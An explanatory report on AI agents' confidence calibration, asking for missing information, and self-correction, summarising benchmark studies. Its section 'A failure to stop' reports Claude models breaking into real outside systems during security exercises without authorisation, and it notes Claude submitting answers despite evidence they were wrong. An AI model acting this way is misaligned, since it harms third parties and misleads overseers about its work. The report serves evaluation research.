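Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks that it gives an 80% chance of success. Testers sort the tasks into bands, often ten, by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band.

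Discrimination is an agent's ability to give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The Brier score reflects both. If *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is the average of (*c* − *y*)² over all tasks, so lower is better. For a task with a true chance of success *p*, the expected value is:

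(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

An agent scores best by stating its true chance of success, which makes the first term zero. The second term is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1, so an agent also scores better if it can identify the tasks it is almost certain to complete or fail.

Suppose three agents each schedule ten invoices and get seven right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
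|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the seven it gets right, 95% on the other three | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 100% on five, all right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The agent that always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a company choose which invoices to review. The agent that reports either 99% or 95% is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but a company that knew how its confidence related to its errors could review every invoice below 97% and catch all three errors.

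Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Someone with a record of past results can replace a stated confidence of 95% with the agent's usual success rate at that confidence. This doesn't change how the tasks are ranked by confidence, so it can't improve the AUROC.

### What discrimination is worth when an agent hands over work

Suppose an agent would succeed on 70 of 100 tasks and hands over the 30 it is least sure about. With perfect discrimination, those 30 are the ones it would have failed, and it makes no errors on the 70 it keeps. If its confidence is useless, the 70 it keeps are effectively a random sample, so it gets 30% of them, or 21, wrong. It also hands over 21 tasks that it would have got right.

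Real agents fall between these extremes. The middle rows below assume that the confidence scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC | Wrong among the 70 tasks kept | Handed over unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the agent makes an error on one in every seven tasks it keeps. At 0.60, handing over 30 tasks removes only three more errors than picking the 30 at random.

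### Overconfidence on programming tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Each model attempted the tasks as a coding agent. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before and after each run. It saw only the task and the existing code before the run, and also saw the proposed change (the patch) afterward. It had read-only access so it could not look up the test results.

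In a further version, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average confidence, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Actual success | Before the run | After the run | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
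| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate was far too high. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time, but even after finishing the work it estimated its chance of success at 77%. Asking several models would not have helped much, because before the run all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

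Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, was also weak. Under the bell-curve assumption, if Claude Opus 4.5 kept only the 27 tasks it was most confident about before starting, it would get about 11 right, compared with seven if it picked 27 at random.

All three models discriminated slightly better before the run than after it, although they had less information, but none of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent's estimate before the run was 45%, and its stated reason was that the name of a browser setting probably couldn't be found without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%,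 but the patch failed.

The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

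### What looking for bugs changed

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error for all three models, for instance from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct because it matched the surrounding code. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, correctly found that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

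But lowering confidence improves the calibration of any overconfident agent, whether or not it has found a real bug. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on good and bad patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction had only made the model less confident overall. Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's scores gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30.

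Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. This looks like an improvement in telling good patches from bad ones, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

### Whether agents judge better before or after the work

Other studies contradict the idea that agents judge their chances better before a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the AUROC of the stated confidence was at most 0.60. It was still below 0.70 when 90% of the run was over, then rose to 0.85 at the final step.

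Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to agents switching to new lines of search. On BrowseComp, one of the three tests, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average run had 8.5. An agent's confidence halfway through a run is largely about a line of search it will soon abandon. Consistent with this, confidence became more informative after the last switch.

On command-line tasks, the AUROC was already between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. In these tasks, earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch less often.

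*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated household tasks, where all eight models tested judged the result more accurately after the run than before it. The models remained overconfident, and they often reported progress when an action had changed nothing.

The results probably differ partly because the agents could check different things at the end. An agent can compare its answer to a research question with the clues in the question, but a patch can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer can't run. The agents in the two newer studies could also use their own history, while Kaddour's reviewer saw only the patch, with no record of whether the coding agent had struggled to produce it.

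The agents studied by Li and colleagues were overconfident, even though their confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. At the final step, they stated an average confidence of 65% but were right about 31% of the time. The scores could still be used to flag wrong answers. When final confidence was below 80%, the answer was wrong 95% of the time, but this cut-off caught only 46% of the wrong answers. Raising it to 90% caught 76% of them, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting after a low final score also produced more correct answers than pausing to reflect whenever confidence dropped during the run.

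### What the Princeton study found

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that 2024 model a calibration error of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Princeton's *taubench airline* page gives GPT-5.2 a calibration error of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57. The calibration error more than halved, but the newer model's confidence was still of little use for choosing which bookings to review.

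Rabanser and colleagues also checked how much accuracy each agent would gain by skipping the tasks it was least sure about. On τ-bench, most agents gained nothing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained a little. On GAIA, most agents gained something. Discrimination is somewhat better on GAIA but has stalled there. It has improved on τ-bench but is still poor, and that trend is uncertain because the strongest models fail few of the benchmark's 26 tasks.

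More accurate agents do not necessarily have better discrimination. Averaged over both tests, the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.54. The agent with the best discrimination is right 74.6% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.75.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference in calibration probably comes from how hard the tasks were. An agent that always predicts an 80% chance of success is overconfident by 58 percentage points if it succeeds 22% of the time, and perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time. The models in Kaddour's study succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, while the newest models in the Princeton study succeeded on more than 70%.

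The dashboard, which scores calibration as 1 minus the calibration error, shows the same pattern. The three agents with accuracy below 30% have calibration scores between 0.36 and 0.56, and the five with accuracy above 70% have scores between 0.80 and 0.93. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore have come from agents' accuracy rising to match their confidence, without the agents getting better at predicting when they would fail. This can't explain all of the improvement, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

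A difference in models can't be the main reason either, because both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Rabanser and colleagues single it out as well calibrated on GAIA, but on SWE-bench Pro its confidence after the run was 34 points too high.

The wording of the question also affects how confident agents say they are. The Princeton prompt included a reminder of possible errors and ambiguities, while Kaddour's standard prompt contained instructions to review the patch and give an estimate. In Kaddour's study, instructing agents to look for bugs lowered their average confidence by 12 to 15 points.

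Faulty answer keys can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 bookings right and states 90% confidence each time. If the key wrongly marks 20 of the correct bookings as failures, the agent's measured success rate is 70%, and it looks overconfident by 20 points. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other aspect of reliability, and calibration improved most of all.

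Grading errors could also explain part of Kaddour's result, if the SWE-bench Pro tests reject some valid patches. But they could explain all of Gemini's 55-point gap only if 55 of its 78 failed patches were valid, which is hard to believe.

Neither study finds that leading agents can reliably pick out their own failures. The studies differ mainly on calibration, which matters less for delegating work to agents.

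### Methods that improve the signal

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to show a model its past successes and failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models, though not all, became less overconfident after seeing this record and then made better choices about which tasks to attempt.

Three methods from 2026 go further. These are examples of their results, each compared with a simpler signal from the same study:

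| Method | Task | Compared with | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory features | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Stated confidence | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| Trajectory features | Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |
| Internal state | Database queries, Qwen 14B | Word probabilities | 0.018 → 0.055 | 0.624 → 0.842 |
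| Training on outcomes | Household tasks, first three steps | Same model before training | 0.277 → 0.05–0.13 | 0.689 → 0.74–0.79 |

Calibration generally improved far more than discrimination. The internal-state method did the opposite, improving discrimination a great deal while calibration became slightly worse.

#### Trajectory features

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated 48 features from the probabilities an agent assigned to the words it wrote. The features include how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, and their pattern at the beginning and end of the run. A simple statistical model, fitted to a few hundred runs with known outcomes, uses these features to estimate a run's chance of success.

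On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the method nearly eliminated the calibration error but barely improved the AUROC. It had mostly learned that the agent usually fails, and that would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

The method also needs examples of similar tasks. When the researchers fitted it to simple factual questions and used it on the GPQA science questions, the calibration error was 0.304 instead of 0.102, and the AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.629. A version fitted to seven different sets of questions was better calibrated on GAIA, which was not among them, with an error of 0.118, but its AUROC there was only 0.647.

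#### Internal state

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the activity in the model's last layer at the end of each action, averaged it over the run, and trained a small classifier to predict success from it. They tested three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks of at most ten turns. Predictions from word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.55, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.70 for trajectory features and 0.76 for last-layer activity.

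Mammen and colleagues did not ask the agents how confident they were, so we can't tell whether the agents knew they were failing and didn't report it. Each model also tried each task only once, so the program may have learned to recognise difficult tasks instead of failing attempts. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task, internal activity predicted failure barely better than guessing.

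#### Training on outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to better estimate its chance of success. With every action, the agent stated its confidence *c* that the whole run would succeed. Once the outcome was known, it received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *y*)² for each estimate, where *y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success.

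Hathidara began with recorded runs from household tasks, text games and online shopping. The AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79–0.86. Long runs are more likely to fail, so any score that falls over time will look informative.

A second experiment, in which the agent learned from its own attempts at household tasks, avoided this problem by also examining the early steps separately. Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to less than 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But the agent also got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64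 and 0.70.

The agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but it did not get measurably better at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. In the text games, it improved at this in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full run. The training is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over at the start than for deciding when to stop.

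On the household tasks, the agent's success rate stayed at about 20% throughout training. An agent can therefore get better at estimating its chances without getting better at the task, as the judgment explanation requires. But Hathidara's agent was a small model, and its confidence was still only a rough guide to whether it would succeed. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training.

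## Testing whether an agent asks when information is missing

Even a rough estimate of its chance of success is useful if the agent acts on it, and often the cheapest way to act on it is to ask a question. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p* if it goes ahead alone and with probability *q* if it gets an answer first. A failure costs *L*, and a question costs *c*, mostly in the time of the person who answers. Going ahead alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, while asking has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

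(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*

In the invoice case, say the agent is right 70% of the time if it guesses when the 30 days begin, and 98% of the time if it asks the purchasing department. Asking costs $5 of a colleague's time. If the supplier charges $10 for a late payment, asking saves $2.80 on average, so the agent should guess. If the charge is $100, asking saves $28 on average, so the agent should ask.

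An overconfident agent may fail to ask because it underestimates the value of an answer. If its chance of guessing right is 70% but it estimates 95%, it will expect an answer to save only $3 on the $100 charge. It will go ahead without asking, at an average net loss of $23 per invoice. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated their chances of success by more than 25 percentage points.

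To know when to ask, an agent has to notice that a particular piece of information is missing and that somebody has it. Low confidence alone is not a reason to ask. If a task is hard but no information is missing, *p* is low but *q* is just as low, because nobody's answer would make the task easier.

### Why instructions have gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that written requirements never capture everything people want. They can be incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or out of date. For example, a company's network and billing teams may interpret an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic differently.

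Asking can't supply all the missing information, because people often find out what they want only when they see a result. A manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid one. Experienced employees can fill some gaps from their knowledge of the organisation, which agents often lack. Agents can also make matters worse by inventing requirements, such as a rule that database entries be deleted after 30 days.

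### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench, the test by Trinh and colleagues, contains 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. People put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value is missing, in 36% a request is ambiguous, and in 22% two instructions contradict each other. One database task is to count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

Trinh and colleagues ran each model under three conditions:

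1. The agent gets the task with the gaps and can't ask anyone.
2. The agent gets the task with all the missing information supplied at the start.
3. The agent gets the task with the gaps and a tool for asking a person.

A language model plays the person. If a question targets one of the gaps, it returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

Two numbers describe how well an agent asks. Precision is the share of its questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. The test combines them into one score:

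Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of the gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

### What the first models scored

The success rates in this table are pass@3 (at least one success in three runs):

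| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
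| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

All four models did far worse when they had to work out what to ask, even though they were told in their instructions that a knowledgeable colleague was available. The two GPT models found few gaps in either the software or the database tasks, while the other two found fewer in the software tasks than in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming patterns that they can easily make a plausible guess, whereas an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap.

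The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and tended to act on wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 based its query on a database column that the documentation described as nonexistent. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them were about missing information.

Claude asked between four and five questions per task and sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This is the clearest failure of judgment in the study, because Claude had already noticed the problem. But the evidence is limited. Of the 20 database failures in which Claude could ask questions and had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, eight involved submitting an answer despite evidence that it was wrong. The figure was nine of 20 when Claude could not ask.

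### How much of the drop comes from poor judgment

Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgment, rather than ability, limits these agents. The size of the drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they selected tasks that would produce a drop. They kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking and that at least one model could solve nearly 90% of the time with full information. They also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. Ordinary work contains many gaps that a sensible guess would fill, so failing to ask would usually do less harm there.

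The success rates also fall steeply because an agent has to find every gap to complete a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61.2% chance of finding each gap in a database task, it would find all four in about 14% of runs. The chance that at least one of three runs found all four would be 36%, close to Claude's actual success rate of 39.3%. The same calculation gives 33% for Gemini, which scored 35.3%. It gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which scored 17.3%, so the gaps that model found must have been concentrated in a few tasks. An agent that found 90% of gaps would still find all four in only about two-thirds of runs.

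Some good questions also go unanswered. The language model that plays the colleague recognised 91% of the questions that human labellers marked as relevant. It rejects broad questions and fills in at most one gap at a time, even if a question covers two. A real colleague would probably be more helpful.

Trinh and colleagues also report no human score for solving the tasks, although people wrote the gaps and checked them in five or six rounds of review. A good engineer would presumably find more than a third of the gaps in a software task, but might well miss one out of four.

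### Finding a gap and asking about it

An agent may fail to ask because it didn't notice that information was missing, or because it noticed and went ahead anyway. Only the second is clearly a failure of judgment. Noticing missing information takes some of the same skills as doing the task, including reading closely and knowing what a complete instruction would contain, and it also takes exploration. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, its recall dropped from 61% to 11%.

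Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one gap that would stop a competent person from implementing the method as intended. People had run into 163 of these gaps while trying to reproduce published work, and the rest were artificial. In one task, 13 models had to find the gap. In another, the researchers told the models what the gap was and asked them to write a question or say where to look for the answer.

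On the real gaps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 9.6% for finding the gap, averaged across ten categories, and 80.6% for following it up once it knew what the gap was. The 9.6% understates how often the model found a gap, because it also had to put each gap in the right category. Without that requirement, the share of real gaps it found rose from 16.0% to 40.5%, still about half its score for following up.

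Some of the difficulty may come from the test format, since the models only read a description of the methods, while the people who ran into the real gaps were trying to put the methods into practice. But the models had no further work to do, so eagerness to proceed probably wasn't why they missed the gaps. For these models, much of what looks like unwillingness to ask is probably a failure to notice that information is missing. The chance that nobody steps in (*n* in the formula for the chance of failure) therefore depends partly on skill.

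*SWE-Clar* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software built from scratch. An agent questions a simulated client whose full requirements it can't see. The test has 512 questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund, and separate acceptance tests for the finished program. The results can therefore distinguish an agent that never learned the refund rule from one that learned it but programmed it wrongly.

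### Prompting an agent to look for gaps

One remedy for agents that overlook missing information is to tell them to check for it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate their confidence in the next action and their "request uncertainty" at every step. Request uncertainty was 0 if the request was complete, 0.5 if it left open something the user probably cared about, and 1 if it lacked critical details. The agent had to ask for clarification if this score was 0.5 or higher. Using two scores separates a hard task from an incomplete one, which a single confidence score can't do.

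Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks and removed details from half of them. A shopping request might leave out the colour, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The F1 score combines the share of incomplete tasks where the model asked a question with the share of its questions that were about incomplete tasks.

On the household tasks, the average F1 with the two scores was 0.68, which was 73% higher than with a single confidence score (0.39) and 36% higher than with a method that let the agent see its earlier confidence scores. But since half of the tasks were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. A fairer measure is how often the agents were right about whether to ask. This rose from 58% to 68% on the household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. On the shopping tasks, agents with the two scores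 were right only 49% of the time.

Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. Across all five sets of tasks in the study, including three with no details removed, success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with both, a drop small enough to be chance. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself.

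### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The penalty was small enough that, even without the final reward, asking a question raised the expected reward if it had more than a one in four chance of targeting a gap.

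After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model asked more precise questions, found more of the gaps and completed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other kind, though by less. The reward did not depend on whether the final code or query was correct, so the higher success rate probably came from better questions rather than better programming.

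Trinh and colleagues see the transfer between the two kinds of task as evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognise when it can't resolve something alone. But every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so some of the transfer could come from the model simply learning to always keep looking for something to ask. A test that included tasks with no missing information would show whether the trained model also avoids unnecessary questions.

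### How newer models compare

Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, these were some of the scores in early December 2026:

| Model | HiL-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
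| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |

These scores are comparable only with each other, because some older models score higher here than in the original study. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, succeeded on 24% of all tasks in that study. Even so, the best score has doubled since Opus 4.6, which led the first models tested, so the problem was not a permanent weakness of language models.

Scores on HiL-Bench have not simply risen with general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5, although the difference is within the margin of error. Scale Labs, which hosts the leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon solve more than 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the test that supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks. On HiL-Bench, where the instructions have gaps, the same two models succeed around 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks and harnesses differ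 and HiL-Bench also includes database work, but a difference of about 40 points is hard to attribute to programming ability.

It is less clear whether the newest models are better at noticing missing information, more willing to ask for it, or both. Two thirds of the HiL-Bench tasks are public, so developers could also have trained models on similar tasks.

### When the answer arrives

The rule for when asking pays treats *q* as fixed, but an answer loses value once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at set points in the run, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. These are the pass@3 rates on one of their three sets of tasks, which tests the use of software tools:

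| When the information arrived | Goal was unclear | Source of data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying an unclear goal almost immediately helped nearly as much as stating it clearly at the start, but waiting until 30% of the way through the task lost most of the benefit. The benefit of supplying a missing data source declined more gradually. Each figure comes from at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

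Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide for themselves whether and when to ask, in 300 sessions of simulated office work where the instructions were always missing something. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. If the pattern in the table also holds for office work, that is too late to help much with an unclear goal.

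GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and the researchers call it an over-asker. That rate alone does not show that it asked too often, because every session had a gap, although some gaps were harmless and did not need a question.

Agents also can't ask everything at the start, because Claude found few of the HiL-Bench gaps before it looked at the database. A sensible compromise would be to read widely first, then ask questions, then make changes. In the invoice case, the agent would read the contract and ask about the 30 days before booking the transfer.

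### How often agents stop in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty.

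A model grouped the reasons for these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was for the kind of gap that HiL-Bench tests. Complex tasks also involve more decisions to ask about, so a higher rate of questions does not mean that the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have prompted others.

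The data also can't show how many gaps Claude Code missed, since nobody knows how many there were. In 32% of interruptions, people said they stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct something. The agent presumably should have asked in some of these cases.

### A failure to stop

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

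In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the network. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Under the rule for asking, the agent clearly should have asked, because the possible harm was large and asking would have taken little effort. But most of the harm fell on an outside company, and a test that scores only whether the agent completes the exercise leaves that harm out of *L*. This makes going ahead without asking look better than it is.

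Another incident shows that being in the middle of a task can distort a model's judgment. During the run, Claude Mythos 5 clearly identified only about 1% of the responses it received as signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed the same responses one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence, so its failure during the run is better explained by poor judgment than by a lack of skill.

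The agents also had nobody to ask and, in at least one case, no clear way to give up. An internal research model began attacking outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. Anthropic reran that incident with one change to the instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. So some failures to stop may be easier to fix by changing the instructions and the harness than by changing the model.

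## Testing whether an agent finds and repairs its own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of reviewing its own answers. Agents now have feedback that those models lacked, because they can run and test a program and look at the result.

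Final scores don't measure how well agents use this feedback, since an agent can succeed by being right from the start or by repairing its errors. When work passes its tests, it may be right, or the tests may have missed an error. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know whether the work was right when the agent checked it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*

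### Grading the work before the agent checks it

Luo and colleagues ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. They then analysed each run in four steps:

1. Three language models read the trajectory and locate the candidate solution, which is the first complete answer the agent produced, down to the exact command that finished it.
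2. A program replays the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the computer, stops at that point and runs the task's official tests. This grades the candidate.
3. The three models classify the agent's first round of checks, up to its next repair. The checks either exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result. The models don't see the grade.
4. The researchers compare the grade with the outcome of the checks, and use the final grade to see whether the agent repaired any error.

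In one run, counted as an error exposed and repaired, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its candidate proof looked finished, but the replay graded it as wrong. The agent then ran the proof checker, which rejected one line, and rewrote that part until the checker accepted the proof.

The replay worked for 98% of the runs submitted to it. The labels are less certain, because each of the three models matched the human labels 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs that people had reviewed. The researchers used the majority label for nearly all runs.

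| What the study measured | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent checked its candidate | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Wrong candidates in which the checks exposed an error | 61.4% | 49–72% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 24–76% |
| Candidates with an exposed error that really were wrong | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Candidates that passed the agent's checks and really were right | 51.5% | 30–67% |

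The agents almost always checked something, although the harness did not tell them to. So the simplest version of the judgment explanation, that agents don't check their work, is wrong on these tasks. But even listing a folder to see whether a file exists counted as a check, so the 99.5% figure doesn't show that the agents checked enough.

A passed check was weak evidence that the work was right. Before any checks, 32% of candidates were right, compared with 52% of those that passed. Errors that a check exposed were almost always real, so finding one was much more informative than a pass.

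Work after the candidate stage still raised the average success rate from 32% to 57%. Some agents may write a quick draft because they expect to test it, so the 32% may understate how well they would do if they had to be right the first time.

### What happens to wrong candidates

Based on these averages, about 32 of 100 typical runs produce a correct candidate and 68 produce a wrong one. The first checks miss 26 of the wrong candidates and catch 42, of which the agent repairs 21. Adding these to the 32 correct candidates gives 53 successes.

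If the checks exposed all 68 errors and agents repaired the same share as now, there would be 66 successes. If the checks stayed the same but agents repaired every exposed error, there would be 74. Repair therefore looks like the bigger problem, but the average combines two very different groups of agents. The same calculation for each agent gives these results per 100 runs, rounded to whole numbers:

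| Agent | Right at first | Error missed by first checks | Error exposed, not repaired | Error exposed and repaired | Actual final success |
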